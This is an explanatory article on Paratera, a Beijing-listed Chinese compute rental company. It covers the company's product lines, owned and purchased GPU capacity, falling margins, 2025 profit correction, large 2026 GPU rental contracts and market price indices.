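# Beijing Parallel Technology (Paratera) and China's compute rental market

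## What does Paratera sell, and where does its computing power come from?

Beijing Parallel Technology Co. (北京并行科技股份有限公司, or 并行科技 for short), which uses the name Paratera in English, sells computing time to universities, research institutes and companies in China. This business is called compute rental (算力租赁), and customers pay by the hour, month or year to use processors they don't own. Paratera started out in scientific supercomputing and now makes most of its revenue from renting out chips used to train and run AI models. Its shares have traded on the Beijing Stock Exchange since 1 November 2023, so it has to publish accounts, in a market where prices and chip sources are mostly private.

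Customers rent time on classic supercomputers, which are built from CPUs, and on GPU clusters. A CPU, or ordinary processor, has perhaps a few dozen cores, each of which can work through a long and varied chain of instructions. A classic supercomputer joins thousands of CPUs by a fast network so that one big simulation, such as a weather forecast or the airflow over a wing, can run in pieces on all of them at once. A GPU, a chip first developed for computer graphics, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers together. This suits AI training, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A GPU cluster puts several of these chips in each server, commonly eight, and links the servers so that they can train one model jointly. The two kinds of machine overlap in use, since many scientific programs also run on GPUs.

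Leading Chinese universities and companies used to build their own computing clusters, and renting is a newer practice. The *发行保荐书* (2023), the letter in which the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC, 中金公司) sponsored Paratera's listing, gives a large outlay, slow purchasing, difficult maintenance and late hardware replacement as common complaints about building clusters. Even so, cloud services had reached only 10.5% of the Chinese supercomputing market in 2021, according to an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan cited in the letter.

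### From software to a stock market listing

Chen Jian, who founded Paratera in February 2007, came to computing as a user. He entered Tsinghua University in 1993 to study fluid mechanics, which needs heavy calculation to model real flows, according to an interview for the newspaper China Securities Journal (杨, 2025, *并行科技：抓住算力服务本质*). Paratera first sold software for monitoring and speeding up programs on large clusters, and it still lists two of those products, Paramon and Paratune. It later began selling time on the clusters themselves, which brought in 80% of revenue by 2020.

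Paratera's shares began trading in November 2016 on a national over-the-counter market for small firms. In May 2022 shareholders approved a move to the Beijing exchange, with a minimum price of 52.88 yuan a share and a plan to spend 614 million yuan on three projects. Paratera was losing money at the time, including 112 million yuan in 2022. In September 2023 its board dropped the minimum price, and the share sale raised about 290 million yuan, less than half of the planned spending.

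All three projects concerned supercomputing: a platform linking clusters, an upgrade of the service for particular industries, and tools for putting engineering software online. That plan was soon out of date. In November and December 2023, the first two months after the listing, Paratera disclosed purchases of 317 AI servers, according to *超算云龙头布局 AI 算力第二曲线，技术与算力资源巩固领先壁垒*, a report for the brokerage Kaiyuan Securities (诸 and 赵, 2024).

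### The product lines

Paratera divides its rental business into a general cloud, an industry cloud and an AI cloud. The general cloud offers CPU time with a standard set of tools and no customization, mostly what a physics or chemistry group needs. It is the most basic form of the old supercomputing cloud (超算云).

The industry cloud uses CPUs and GPUs and integrates them with the customer's own systems. 诸 and 赵 give the example of weather and ocean forecasters, who take in data from many sources, need each run to finish on time, and produce a huge amount of output. Paratera therefore offers them data downloads, private network links, and interfaces that let their software submit and track jobs automatically. It sells manufacturers a hybrid arrangement, in which they keep their files and a small cluster on site and run heavy calculations off site.

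The AI cloud (智算云) rents out GPUs for training models and for inference (running trained models). Customers can rent whole physical servers ("bare metal"), which avoids the slowdown from dividing a machine up in software. This line has driven the company's recent growth, and its revenue rose by more than 175% in the first half of 2025, according to 杨.

Paratera also builds clusters for customers who want their own, sells software and maintenance, and helps run HPC China, the national conference on high-performance computing, which doubles as advertising. These side businesses together made up about 8% of revenue in 2025, based on the figures in the company's annual report (并行科技, *2025年度报告*).

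### How one job runs

A materials scientist at a university who wants to simulate a new alloy can open a Paratera account in five minutes, according to Chen. Small customers register themselves, and salespeople handle the large ones. Some customers come through resellers, who can open and top up accounts, while Paratera provides the computing.

Someone then has to choose a cluster, because processors, memory and networks differ from site to site, and a program that runs well on one cluster can run very slowly on another. Paratera's staff advise on the choice, and its software can estimate the cost beforehand. The company also installs common scientific programs at several sites and in several versions, so that the same job can run in more than one place. The scientist uploads her data and either types commands, as she would on a local cluster, or picks her program from a menu.

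Scheduling happens at two levels. Software above the individual clusters handles the differences between them by managing the user's accounts at the various sites, moving and synchronising her data, and spreading the load. Inside the chosen cluster, a second scheduler assigns processors to the job. It can also wrap the job in a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs and makes it easier to move work between different kinds of machines. The user can check on the simulation from her phone while it runs, then view the results in 3D without downloading them.

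Customers who pay by usage are billed for the number of core-hours or GPU-hours they use, multiplied by the hourly price. A job that occupies 500 cores for 20 hours uses 10,000 core-hours, and a small AI team that takes eight GPUs for a full day uses 192 GPU-hours. Customers with steady needs can instead lease a fixed amount of capacity by the month or year. The newest billing unit is the token, a word or fragment of a word. The customer sends text to a model that Paratera operates and pays for the amount of text the model handles, without choosing any hardware.

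Metering usage is hard because the records come from many sites under different management. In 2025 Paratera finished the core of a system that collects them centrally, retries failed transfers and fills in missing records.

Customers commonly pay in advance and draw down a balance. If the balance runs out in the middle of a job, the job keeps running, because stopping a large simulation halfway could waste days of work. Paratera books the extra usage as revenue, and a university customer then has to hold a tender and sign a new contract before it can pay. Some universities also exempt small purchases from contract approval, so work has at times begun without a contract. 中金公司 lists both practices as legal risks, since a customer could refuse to pay.

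### What Paratera adds to raw capacity

Many firms can rent out servers by the hour. Paratera claims to offer more value through its scheduling, software tuning and support, but the evidence for these is uneven.

Paratera's usage records have had the closest outside scrutiny. Before the listing, CICC hired Ernst & Young's Chinese consulting arm to examine the company's information systems and core databases. In the audit for 2025, the auditor's own IT specialists tested the supercomputing business system because so much revenue depends on it. These checks are decent evidence that the platform exists and records usage correctly, but they have little bearing on whether jobs run faster there than elsewhere.

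Paratera held 33 patents at the end of 2025, and 93 of its roughly 430 employees work in research. Its annual report includes a long list of development projects, where the company is more candid than in its marketing. Paratera describes its control panel and the software for managing resources across sites as running in production. Its "intelligent" operations system was still being built, with some automated routines proven only in a test environment, and the company was still exploring the use of large AI models to find the causes of faults.

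Most of the public evidence on the technology's speed and cost comes from Paratera itself. CICC says the technology markedly raises useful performance per yuan but gives no measurement. According to Chen, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its model in early 2025, running the full version cost Paratera 130 yuan per million tokens, while DeepSeek was charging 16 yuan on its own site. By November, he told Yang, better algorithms and scheduling had brought the cost below 4 yuan on the same hardware, and below 1 yuan for work that could wait. This thirtyfold drop started from a cost eight times DeepSeek's price, so it is better evidence that an untuned installation wastes most of its hardware than that Paratera tunes better than its rivals.

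Paratera's support may be harder to copy. The company offers help around the clock and, by Chen's count, serves more than 50,000 users in education and research. Serving them takes so much work that many large technology firms have left that market. Chen also sees these users as a source of future business, because several leading AI companies among his customers, which he does not name, were university research groups three to five years earlier.

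### Purchased and co-built capacity

Paratera gets its computing power in two ways. It rents purchased capacity (外购) from other owners and resells it, while co-built capacity (共建) runs on servers that Paratera owns. The term "co-built" is a little misleading, because the partner typically contributes a data centre where Paratera rents cabinets and the operator supplies electricity, cooling and daily upkeep. If the operator maintains the machines badly, Paratera bears the loss, and if the two cannot agree on a renewal, Paratera has to move its servers elsewhere.

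Paratera first bought computing time from supercomputing centres, and now also buys it from telecom operators and other compute providers. The centres compete with Paratera by selling time directly to some of the same customers. 中金公司 warned investors that a centre could raise its prices, restrict access or end the relationship. Paratera pays deposits to its compute suppliers and counts as inventory any purchased time that customers have not yet used. Both the deposits and the unused time grew in 2025. The company therefore takes on some risk even with machines it does not own, because it may not be able to sell all the time it buys.

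CICC names no supercomputing centre, and in its 2025 annual report Paratera identifies its five largest suppliers only as A to E, citing commercial secrecy. Those five accounted for 59% of purchases. That share implies total purchases of about 2.07 billion yuan, more than twice Paratera's cost of providing its services that year, so the five very probably include sellers of servers as well as sellers of computing time.

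Paratera signed a framework agreement with Huawei Cloud in February 2024 that covers cooperation on AI computing. Lenovo supplies hardware. On Lenovo's marketing page *Lifting cloud services to new heights of agility*, a Paratera vice-president compares Lenovo to a power plant and his own company to the power grid. The comparison fits purchased capacity reasonably well but co-built capacity poorly, because Paratera also owns the machines that provide it.

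Paratera runs part of its business through a subsidiary, Beijing Beilong Super Cloud Computing (北龙超云). In 2025, Beilong reported a profit of 2.4 million yuan on revenue of 363 million yuan. That revenue equals about a third of the group's total, though some of it may come from sales to other parts of the group. Beilong and Paratera jointly hold patents on job scheduling and on predicting how fast a program will run. Paratera also has a seat on the council of a supercomputing alliance under the Computer Network Information Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy.

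In the 2025 interview, the company claimed access to 47 AI computing centres and 15 supercomputing centres, with over 2 million CPU cores and more than 50,000 GPUs. These figures cover all the capacity its platform can send work to, whether or not Paratera owns it or has paid for it. Most of the GPUs almost certainly belong to others. Paratera's fixed assets had a total book value of 1.04 billion yuan at the end of 2025. That is about 21,000 yuan per GPU if spread over 50,000 GPUs, and it would also have to cover the servers around them, the networks and every CPU cluster.

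### The move west

Owned capacity has nevertheless grown fast. 诸 and 赵 found that co-built capacity already accounted for 75% of revenue in the last quarter of 2022, when the company still mainly sold CPU time. Fixed assets were then 256 million yuan, and they quadrupled over the next three years. At the end of 2025, the company had another 113 million yuan of construction in progress, mainly equipment that had arrived but was not yet in service.

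Most of Paratera's machines are now in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, and Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Both are hubs in a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), which steers computing from China's crowded east to places with more energy and cooler weather. Paratera stresses that the data centres there are efficient, meaning that little of their electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. Distance matters little for a simulation or training run that lasts for days, as long as the data can be transferred there.

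In 2025 Paratera bought more computing time from others and also expanded its own hardware. It leased equipment through finance companies and sold some older machines. According to 中金公司, Paratera began building up its own hardware because serving customers from it costs less than buying time from others. That holds while customers keep the servers busy, because a server in Zhongwei loses value at the same rate whether or not it is in use.

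## How does Paratera make money, and why did its margins fall as sales grew?

Paratera's revenue rose about three and a half times between 2022 and 2025, and in 2024 the company went from heavy losses to a small profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, jumped in 2024 and has fallen sharply since.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin | Net profit (million yuan) | Operating cash flow (million yuan) | Debt ratio |
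|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 313 | 28.3% | −114.2 | 67 | 82.8% |
| 2023 | 496 | 25.6% | −80.5 | 61 | 69.4% |
| 2024 | 655 | 32.9% | 12.1 | 122 | 76.5% |
| 2025 | 1,110 | 24.2% | 12.2 | 245 | 79.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 946 | 19.2% | 41.9 | 332 | 75.8% |
| January–September 2026 | 1,547 | about 4 points lower than a year earlier | 78.8 | 337 | — |

Net profit here means the part that belongs to Paratera's own shareholders, so the 2022 loss differs slightly from the whole group's 112 million yuan. The debt ratio is total liabilities, including customers' advance payments, divided by total assets. The half-year figures come from 并行科技's unaudited *2026年半年度报告* (2026). The nine-month revenue and profit figures come from the company's announcement, as reported in 东方财富网's *并行科技：前三季度净利润同比增长837.27%* (2026).

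The turnaround came mostly because Paratera's overheads barely grew while its revenue more than doubled. Selling, administration and research together cost 203 million yuan in 2023 and 212 million in 2025. Gross profit was 127 million in 2023, well short of those costs. It reached 269 million in 2025, but finance costs took 31 million of that and provisions for unpaid bills another 24 million, leaving little after overheads.

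### The shift to AI

Paratera's AI cloud revenue grew 142% in 2024 to 270 million yuan, according to its *2024年度报告* (annual report). That was 44% of all compute revenue. General cloud revenue grew 9% to 185 million yuan, and industry cloud revenue grew 20% to 159 million. The AI cloud's gross margin rose from about 16% to 30%.

The AI line has since outgrown the other two combined. It brought in 1,049 million yuan, or 71% of compute revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, up 144% from a year earlier, according to the promotional article *并行科技上市三周年* (财富在线, 2026). The industry cloud brought in 266 million yuan and the general cloud 154 million.

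Paratera changed its revenue categories, which limits comparisons between years. Its 2025 annual report divides compute revenue among enterprises, universities, research institutes and individuals. Enterprise revenue isn't a substitute for AI revenue, because a manufacturer may rent CPUs and a university may rent GPUs. In 2024, enterprises paid Paratera about 304 million yuan, while the AI cloud brought in 270 million. The AI cloud figures for 2023, 2024 and the first nine months of 2025 and 2026 can be compared with one another, as can the customer figures for 2024, 2025 and early 2026. Total compute revenue and its margin can be compared across all these periods, because both breakdowns of 2024 revenue add up to 614 million yuan.

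### Owned servers and purchased capacity

When Paratera buys a server, it spreads the price over the machine's expected life and records part of it as a cost each month. This cost, called depreciation, continues when the machine is idle, as does the cabinet rent. If Paratera borrowed to buy the server, it also owes interest.

This example uses invented round numbers. An eight-GPU server costs 2.4 million yuan and lasts five years, so depreciation is 40,000 yuan a month. Cabinet space, power and upkeep add 10,000. The server would earn 75,000 yuan a month if customers rented it every hour.

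At 90% utilisation the server earns 67,500 yuan a month, which leaves 17,500 after direct costs, a gross margin of 26%. The margin falls to 17% at 80% utilisation and to zero at 67%. At 60% the server loses 5,000 yuan a month. A drop in utilisation from 90% to 80% removes more than 40% of the gross profit because costs barely fall when customers leave. Cutting the rental price reduces profit in the same way.

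Suppose Paratera rents the same server from another owner for 66,000 yuan a month and resells its time at the same price. The margin is 12% if customers buy every hour, and Paratera needs to sell 88% of the hours to break even. But it needs no loan for the hardware, and a mistake costs it money only until the rental contract ends.

Gross margin slightly overstates the owned server's profitability because it excludes interest. At 4% a year, interest on the full purchase price would be 8,000 yuan a month. After interest, the owned server's margin at 90% utilisation is 14%, slightly above the 12% on a fully sold purchased server.

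Adding purchased capacity can also raise profit while lowering the margin. In this example, one owned server at 90% utilisation earns 17,500 yuan at a 26% margin. Adding one fully sold purchased server raises the total to 26,500 yuan but lowers the combined margin to about 19%.

The 财富在线 article puts utilisation of Paratera's own GPUs at 85–90% but does not explain how the company measures it. For instance, a GPU that a customer leases but leaves idle could count as used or unused. If the figure is right, idle machines are probably not the main reason for the low margin.

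### Why the margin fell

*算力高景气延续，盈利能力修复可期* (刘 and 潘, 2026), a Southwest Securities report, attributes Paratera's lower margin in 2025 to the cost of purchased capacity and higher depreciation. *并行科技智算服务翻倍增长 规模效应加速释放* (中财网, 2026), a news brief on broker research, also cites the rising cost of purchased capacity. *并行科技(920493.BJ)* (赵 and 万, 2026) links the lower margin in early 2026 to the company's push for enterprise customers.

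Paratera's compute margin fell from 32% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 because margins dropped in every customer group. The enterprise margin fell from about 36% to 25%, the university margin from 25% to 21%, and the research institute margin from 32% to 15%. The shift towards enterprises didn't cause the decline, since they had the highest margin in 2024. If each group had kept its 2024 margin, the shift would have raised the compute margin to about 33%.

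This explanation fits early 2026 better. The enterprise margin was 12.55% in the first quarter, roughly half its level a year earlier, according to 并行科技's *2026年第一季度报告* (2026). The university margin rose to 35%, and the research margin barely moved. Enterprise revenue grew by 196 million yuan year on year, but gross profit grew by only 11 million. Either the new contracts have much lower margins than the old ones, or margins on the old ones have fallen too.

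The move to AI explains little of the fall in margins by itself. The AI cloud had the lowest margin of the three lines in 2024, but not by much. If each line had kept its 2024 margin, the product mix of January–September 2026 would have given a compute margin of about 31%, only about one percentage point lower than in 2024.

Paratera's balance sheet allows a rough estimate of how depreciation affected the margin. Average fixed assets grew 63%, from about 578 million yuan in 2024 to 942 million in 2025, while revenue grew 70%. If depreciation grew at the same rate as fixed assets, it took about the same share of revenue in both years, so it would explain part of the rise in total costs but not a fall in the margin. The estimate is imprecise because some machines arrive late in the year, and new servers can sit partly idle while Paratera finds customers.

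The remaining explanation is purchased capacity, and the strongest evidence for it comes from the first quarter of 2026. The direct cost of compute services rose by 195 million yuan from a year earlier, to 340 million. Paratera's fixed assets had a book value of 1,089 million yuan at the end of March. Even if the company wrote off all of that over just four years, depreciation would be 68 million a quarter, about a third of the increase in cost. Electricity, cabinets and leased equipment account for some of the rest, but most of it is almost certainly computing time bought from others. Paratera's deposits to outside providers also grew, and the company said these deposits caused the quarter's negative operating cash flow.

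Purchased capacity is therefore the most likely main cause, especially in 2026. Paratera may simply have bought more of it or also paid more per GPU-hour, since "rising cost" could mean either. Lower rental prices could also have reduced margins on both types of capacity. The 财富在线 article argues that buying in bulk gives Paratera more bargaining power over its suppliers. If so, this has not prevented the margin on compute services from halving, from 32% in 2024 to under 16% in early 2026.

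The fall also looks steeper because the compute margin had risen in 2024, from 27% in 2023. About half of the 2025 drop reversed that gain.

### The quality of the profit

Paratera first reported a 2025 net profit of 21.8 million yuan, but the audited figure was 12.2 million. Excluding one-off items, the audit changed a profit of 9.5 million to a loss of about 0.07 million. Paratera published a correction notice on 31 March 2026, and its annual report refers readers to that notice instead of repeating the reasons for the changes.

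The drop in net profit appears to come from tax. Profit before tax rose in the revision, from 8.9 million yuan to 14.3 million, so the drop must have come from the lines below it. In the preliminary version, net profit was 13 million yuan higher than profit before tax, which normally requires a large tax credit. The final version showed a small tax charge instead.

Meanwhile shareholders' equity rose by almost 10 million yuan even though profit had fallen by almost 10 million, so close to 20 million must have entered equity without passing through profit. Tax benefits from employee share options could explain this. When the expected tax deduction exceeds the option cost a company has recorded, accounting rules require it to record the tax benefit on the excess directly in equity. Paratera also named share incentives as one reason for a 19 million yuan rise in its deferred tax assets, which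 are future tax savings. Most likely, the company first counted this benefit as profit and then had to move it to equity. That would be an accounting mistake and not a sign of missing sales, but it was large enough to wipe out the year's underlying profit.

One-off items accounted for all of the 2025 profit. The largest was a gain of 8.4 million yuan from selling older computing equipment, followed by 6 million in government grants. In the first half of 2026, one-off items made up 14.6 million of the 41.9 million yuan in after-tax profit. Before tax, they included 10.7 million from asset sales and 6.9 million from contingent matters outside the normal business, a category that can include lawsuits.

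The sales of old servers are less of a windfall than the "one-off" label implies, because a company that owns thousands of machines will keep replacing them. A gain means that a machine sold for more than its remaining book value, so Paratera had, in effect, charged too much depreciation on it earlier. Excluding all one-off items, profit still rose sixfold, from 4.5 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 27.3 million a year later, but that was less than 3% of the 946 million yuan in revenue.

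Building clusters for customers also lifts Paratera's profit. This business brought in only 6% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 but about a quarter of gross profit. Its 89% margin is too high for ordinary hardware sales. Paratera may have acted as an agent in some deals and recorded only its fee as revenue, which would explain the margin. The cash flows fit this explanation. Customers paid the company 741 million yuan that quarter, well over 200 million more than its revenue, sales tax and changes in customer balances seem to explain, and payments to suppliers were also unusually high. Such fees may not recur every quarter.

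### Prepayments, receivables and debt

Customers who pay in advance give Paratera interest-free funding. The company records each payment as a liability until it delivers the computing, so it settles the liability in GPU-hours or core-hours rather than cash. These prepayments stood at 474 million yuan at the end of 2025. They had reached 745 million by September 2026, according to *并行科技智算服务爆发 高增长确定性强化* (中财网, 2026).

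However, prepayments shrank relative to sales, from 84% of annual revenue at the end of 2023 to 43% at the end of 2025. More customers now pay afterwards, so receivables (unpaid customer bills) grew from 44 million yuan to 246 million over the same period. Based on the turnover rates in the accounts, Paratera waited about 38 days to be paid in 2023 and 64 days in 2025.

By March 2026 receivables had risen to 386 million yuan. That quarter, Paratera set aside 23.6 million yuan for possible bad debts, nearly as much as in all of 2025 and more than the quarter's operating profit. This provision is an estimate that Paratera can reverse if the customers pay. The five biggest customers supplied 41% of revenue in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier, so quarterly profit depends a good deal on when a few large bills come due.

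Operating cash flow looks much healthier than profit, mostly because it excludes the cost of buying servers. Paratera generated 428 million yuan from operations in 2023–2025 but spent a net 1,349 million on investment, nearly all of it on equipment. Share sales, loans and leases covered the gap. Operating cash flow is also uneven. Operations used 20 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and brought in only about 5 million in the third, so all of the nine-month net inflow came from the second quarter.

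Paratera had no long-term bank loans at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, it had 421 million yuan in long-term bank loans and 259 million in short-term loans. The short-term loans rose to 390 million by March 2026. Lenders and leasing companies held claims over servers and related equipment with a book value of 474 million yuan, more than two-fifths of the company's fixed assets. Finance costs quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

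The debt ratio has nevertheless fallen, from 80.4% in September 2025, as 并行科技 reported then, to 75.8% in June 2026. Liabilities grew by 1.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 alone, so repayment explains little of the fall. In those six months, outside shareholders' stake in Paratera's subsidiaries rose from 14 million yuan to about 367 million, including at least 81 million of new money for a subsidiary in Wuhan. But liabilities rose from about four times the equity of Paratera's own shareholders to more than five times.

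Much of the new money is going into hardware. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Paratera disclosed equipment purchases worth 305 million yuan that needed shareholder approval, including 193 million for GPU servers. It often pays suppliers before delivery, and its equipment prepayments rose from 0.5 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 62 million in March 2026. These prepayments earn nothing until the machines go into service.

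Fixed assets then almost doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to 1,986 million yuan, with another 355 million under construction. If the added machines last five years, they will add about 190 million yuan a year in depreciation. Owning more capacity should raise the gross margin if customers use it, because Paratera would rely less on computing time bought from other companies. If they don't, Paratera will still have to repay the loans it took on to own the machines, whereas rental contracts would have expired.

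### How Hongjing compares

Hongjing Technology (宏景科技), another listed Chinese company, added compute services in 2023. All its revenue came from "smart city" projects when it listed in 2022, but by the first half of 2025, 91% came from compute. Its compute margin fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 12.55% in 2024 and 11.75% in the first half of 2025, according to a reply by its auditor, 华兴会计师事务所 (2025), to questions from the Shenzhen stock exchange.

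Hongjing, a newcomer with no supercomputing background, mainly leases out servers that it owns or rents from others, and it also earns money from assembling equipment. Paratera's compute margin was 32% in 2024, compared with 12.55% for Hongjing. The gap may reflect Paratera's software and support, or its many small university accounts, which have less bargaining power than a big AI company. But the margin on Paratera's enterprise business, its fastest-growing, was also 12.55% in the first quarter of 2026.

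A company can still make a profit on a margin that thin if its sales are large enough. Hongjing lost 84 million yuan before one-off items in 2024, then earned 59 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 1,188 million, even though its compute margin was slightly lower.

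## What do its contracts and prices show about demand?

Paratera disclosed three large GPU contracts between July and September 2026. In two of them it rents GPUs from other companies, and in the third it sells computing to a customer.

A Paratera subsidiary in Wuhan rents GPUs from Xinjiang Yinfeng (新疆银丰), a company founded in 2024, for 36 months for up to 165.9 million yuan, according to 并行科技's filing of 1 July 2026. On 16 September the same subsidiary agreed to sell five years of computing to an unnamed "Customer A" for up to 1,912.8 million yuan, according to 第一财经's *并行科技：子公司签订19.13亿元算力服务合同* (2026). Five days later Paratera's board approved a five-year rental from an unnamed "Supplier H" for up to 1,480 million yuan, about 3.2 times the company's net assets at the end of 2025.

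| | Xinjiang Yinfeng | Supplier H | Customer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paratera's role | Renter | Renter | Seller |
| Maximum value (million yuan) | 165.9 | 1,480 | 1,912.8 |
| Length | 36 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| Average per month (million yuan) | 4.6 | 24.6 | 31.9 |
| Start | Delivery by 10 July 2026 | Delivery by 10 January 2027 | Billing from 15 January 2027 |
| VAT | Apparently included | Not stated | Included |

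Shareholders approved the Supplier H rental on 8 October with no votes against, Paratera announced the next day. Only 13 shareholders took part, holding 43.71% of the voting shares. Directors Chen Jian and He Ling, together with five investment partnerships, held two-thirds of the shares present, so outside investors had little say.

Other companies signed similar deals that week. 证券时报's *又一A股公司，签逾19亿元算力大单！* (2026) lists two five-year contracts, one worth 6.45 billion yuan for the software company 赛意信息 and one worth 1.72 billion for 康惠股份, which mainly makes traditional Chinese medicine. Together with Customer A's contract, they total about 10 billion yuan of promised sales.

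Contracts this long suggest that customers fear being unable to get capacity later, but sellers also have reasons to ask for them. 高 (2026), in *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*, interviewed a dealer who avoids small AI start-ups and wants long leases because banks lend more readily against GPUs rented to a stable tenant.

### Paying in advance, and paying to leave

Paratera pays both suppliers monthly, in advance. Yinfeng gets a deposit of one month's fees. Supplier H gets a deposit of two months' fees, and each monthly payment is due at least 15 days before the month begins, according to Paratera's filing on the rental. At 24.6 million yuan a month, Paratera would need about 74 million yuan in cash to cover Supplier H's deposit and the first month before the service starts.

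If Paratera ends the Supplier H contract early without good reason, it owes the entire unpaid balance of the order. After one year that would be about 1.13 billion yuan, due within 20 days. If Paratera makes a payment more than 15 days late, Supplier H can also cut off the service, cancel the contract and demand the unpaid balance.

The suppliers accept matching penalties if they walk away, but those penalties offer little protection if a supplier can't pay them. Yinfeng had net assets of 16 million yuan at the end of May 2026, a tenth of the contract's value. Its total assets were 35 million, which seems far too little to own servers that earn 55 million a year, so it probably rents the machines or still had to buy them. Investors can't make the same check on Supplier H because its accounts are secret.

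Other contracts in the market also require full payment on early exit. 行云科技 (2026), in *公司签订采购算力服务重大合同及框架协议*, disclosed a five-year rental in which it would owe all the remaining fees if it left early. But it can pay for each month up to 90 days after that month begins, which is much easier than Paratera's terms. Short contracts have milder exit terms. 中国科学院深圳先进技术研究院 (2025), in its *人工智能算力技术服务合同*, rented GPUs for one month and owed 20% of the remaining fees if it left without 30 days' notice.

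### Do the two September contracts match?

The dates suggest that Paratera is renting from Supplier H to serve Customer A. Supplier H must deliver five days before Customer A's billing begins, and both contracts run for 60 months. Paratera also says the rental will serve existing orders.

However, Paratera calls the rental a renewal of its existing work with Supplier H and asks for a smooth handover from the old contracts. Some of this capacity may therefore already be serving customers, who may or may not include Customer A.

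Paratera had another possible source. On the day it announced the rental, it disclosed in 并行科技's purchase filing that it planned to buy GPU servers, graphics cards and related equipment for up to 1,310 million yuan. The largest server order, worth up to 450 million yuan, is due within ten weeks of a down payment. If Paratera signed soon after the October vote, those machines would also arrive by early January. The two contracts probably overlap, but the dates alone can't show by how much.

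If they match completely, the difference between them, about 433 million yuan or 22.6% of the sale, is Paratera's margin before the cost of staff, interest and any equipment or technical support it provides to Customer A.

The Supplier H filing puts Paratera's total agreements with this supplier at 1,866 million yuan. Paratera's board resolution shows that 388 million of this came from earlier contracts, and the remaining 1,478 million is the new rental. Comparing the total with the five-year sale makes the margin look much thinner, at 47 million yuan (2.4%), because the total includes the earlier rentals.

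Customer A's price includes value-added tax (VAT), but Paratera doesn't say whether Supplier H's does. Yinfeng has to issue VAT invoices for the amount Paratera pays, which suggests that rental prices normally include tax. If Supplier H's price excludes it, the margin falls to about 18% at the 6% VAT rate for IT services, or 13% at the 13% rate for equipment leasing.

### A rental that looks like a loan

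Paratera records both rentals under China's accounting standard for leases. When the service begins, it adds up the future payments and reduces the total slightly, because money due in five years is worth less than money due today. It records the result as a debt, called a lease liability, and the right to use the GPUs as an asset of about the same size.

At an assumed interest rate of 4% and ignoring tax, the Supplier H payments are worth about 1,340 million yuan at the start. Adding that amount to both assets and liabilities on the June 2026 balance sheet would raise Paratera's debt ratio from 75.8% to about 82%. The debt should first appear in the 2027 accounts, because the service starts in January.

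The same treatment will make some of Paratera's other figures look better. Spread over 60 months, the asset costs 22.4 million yuan a month, less than the 24.6 million Paratera pays. The rest counts as interest, which gross margin leaves out. If the two September contracts match, a deal with a 23% margin in cash would show a gross margin of about 30%. Operating cash flow would also look stronger, because it would include Customer A's payments but not the payments to Supplier H, which would count as repaying debt.

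### If the customer leaves or prices fall

Paratera owes Supplier H the rent whether or not anyone uses the GPUs. Renting normally protects a company that misjudges demand, but a five-year contract with a full exit payment removes most of that protection.

Falling market prices do no direct harm while Customer A keeps paying the agreed price, but it could leave or demand a discount. Suppose the contracts match, and Customer A leaves after two years without paying compensation, when market rents have fallen by 40%. By then, Paratera would have made about 174 million yuan on the difference between Customer A's payments and its own rent. Even if it found new customers for every GPU, they would pay 19.1 million a month, while Paratera would still owe 24.6 million in rent. Over the remaining three years it would lose about 198 million, more than it had made.

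Paratera avoids this loss if Customer A's contract requires a similar exit payment and Customer A can afford it. Neither 第一财经 nor 证券时报 reports the payment or exit terms. The sale is also a framework agreement with a maximum value, so Customer A may be free to order less than that.

The other sellers take a different risk. 康惠股份 plans to spend 1.14 billion yuan on servers to fulfil its 1.72 billion yuan contract. If its customer leaves, 康惠股份 can sell the servers, whereas Paratera has nothing to sell when a rental ends.

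### Why the contracts give no price per GPU-hour

Paratera withholds the number and model of the GPUs. Without the number, readers can't calculate the price of a GPU-hour from the total payment. The model matters too, because an hour on an advanced chip can cost several times as much as an hour on a gaming card.

A contract's total value is not enough to work out how many servers it covers or the price of each. For example, the Yinfeng contract's 4.608 million yuan a month would pay for exactly 96 servers at 48,000 yuan each, 64 at 72,000 or 48 at 96,000. With eight GPUs in each server, those prices come to about 8, 12 and 16 yuan per GPU-hour, all of which are plausible for some chip.

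行云科技's filing has enough detail to estimate a rental price. The company pays 299.6 million yuan for 32 servers over five years, or about 156,000 yuan per server per month. That is roughly 27 yuan per GPU-hour if each server has eight GPUs. This isn't purely a rental price, though, because the deal also includes a three-year extension in which the two companies share profits.

### List prices and the new indices

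Gao's interviews include some prices from Paratera's competitors. Wang Yan, who runs the computing business of a Sichuan company that serves researchers, charges 2–4 yuan per GPU-hour for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and 3.5–5 yuan for the newer 5090. CPU time costs 0.04–0.1 yuan per core-hour. Another dealer rents out servers with Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, for up to 105,000 yuan a month, or about 18 yuan per GPU-hour.

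Wang sets prices to recover hardware costs in four years and raises them when hardware gets more expensive. He still makes only 5–10% on GPUs, compared with about 30% on CPUs, because the cost of advanced chips has risen faster than rents. His experience supports the view that resellers like Paratera can have thin margins even when demand is strong.

Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), best known for its metal prices, began tracking compute rental in 2026. Its first series, launched on 3 July, gives daily prices for individual GPU models by region and contract type. SMM (2026) describes the data as a mix of actual transactions and public listings, but calls them listing prices in its notes on use. The prices are therefore closer to what sellers ask than to what large customers pay.

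The second series, launched on 21 September, combines the rental prices of several chips into one index. SMM (2026) converts each chip into an equivalent amount of Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, and assumes that the customer rents a whole eight-GPU server for at least a month. The price includes VAT, the GPUs' electricity and a basic internet connection, but not technical support. The index stood at 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). An eight-GPU server at that price costs about 97,000 yuan a month.

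The conversion is the index's weak point. Nvidia's H20, one of the chips it covers, does arithmetic far more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory, so it compares badly with the H100 for training and much better for running finished models. SMM's launch notice doesn't give the conversion rates. The index also started too late to show whether rents fell when Paratera's margin did.

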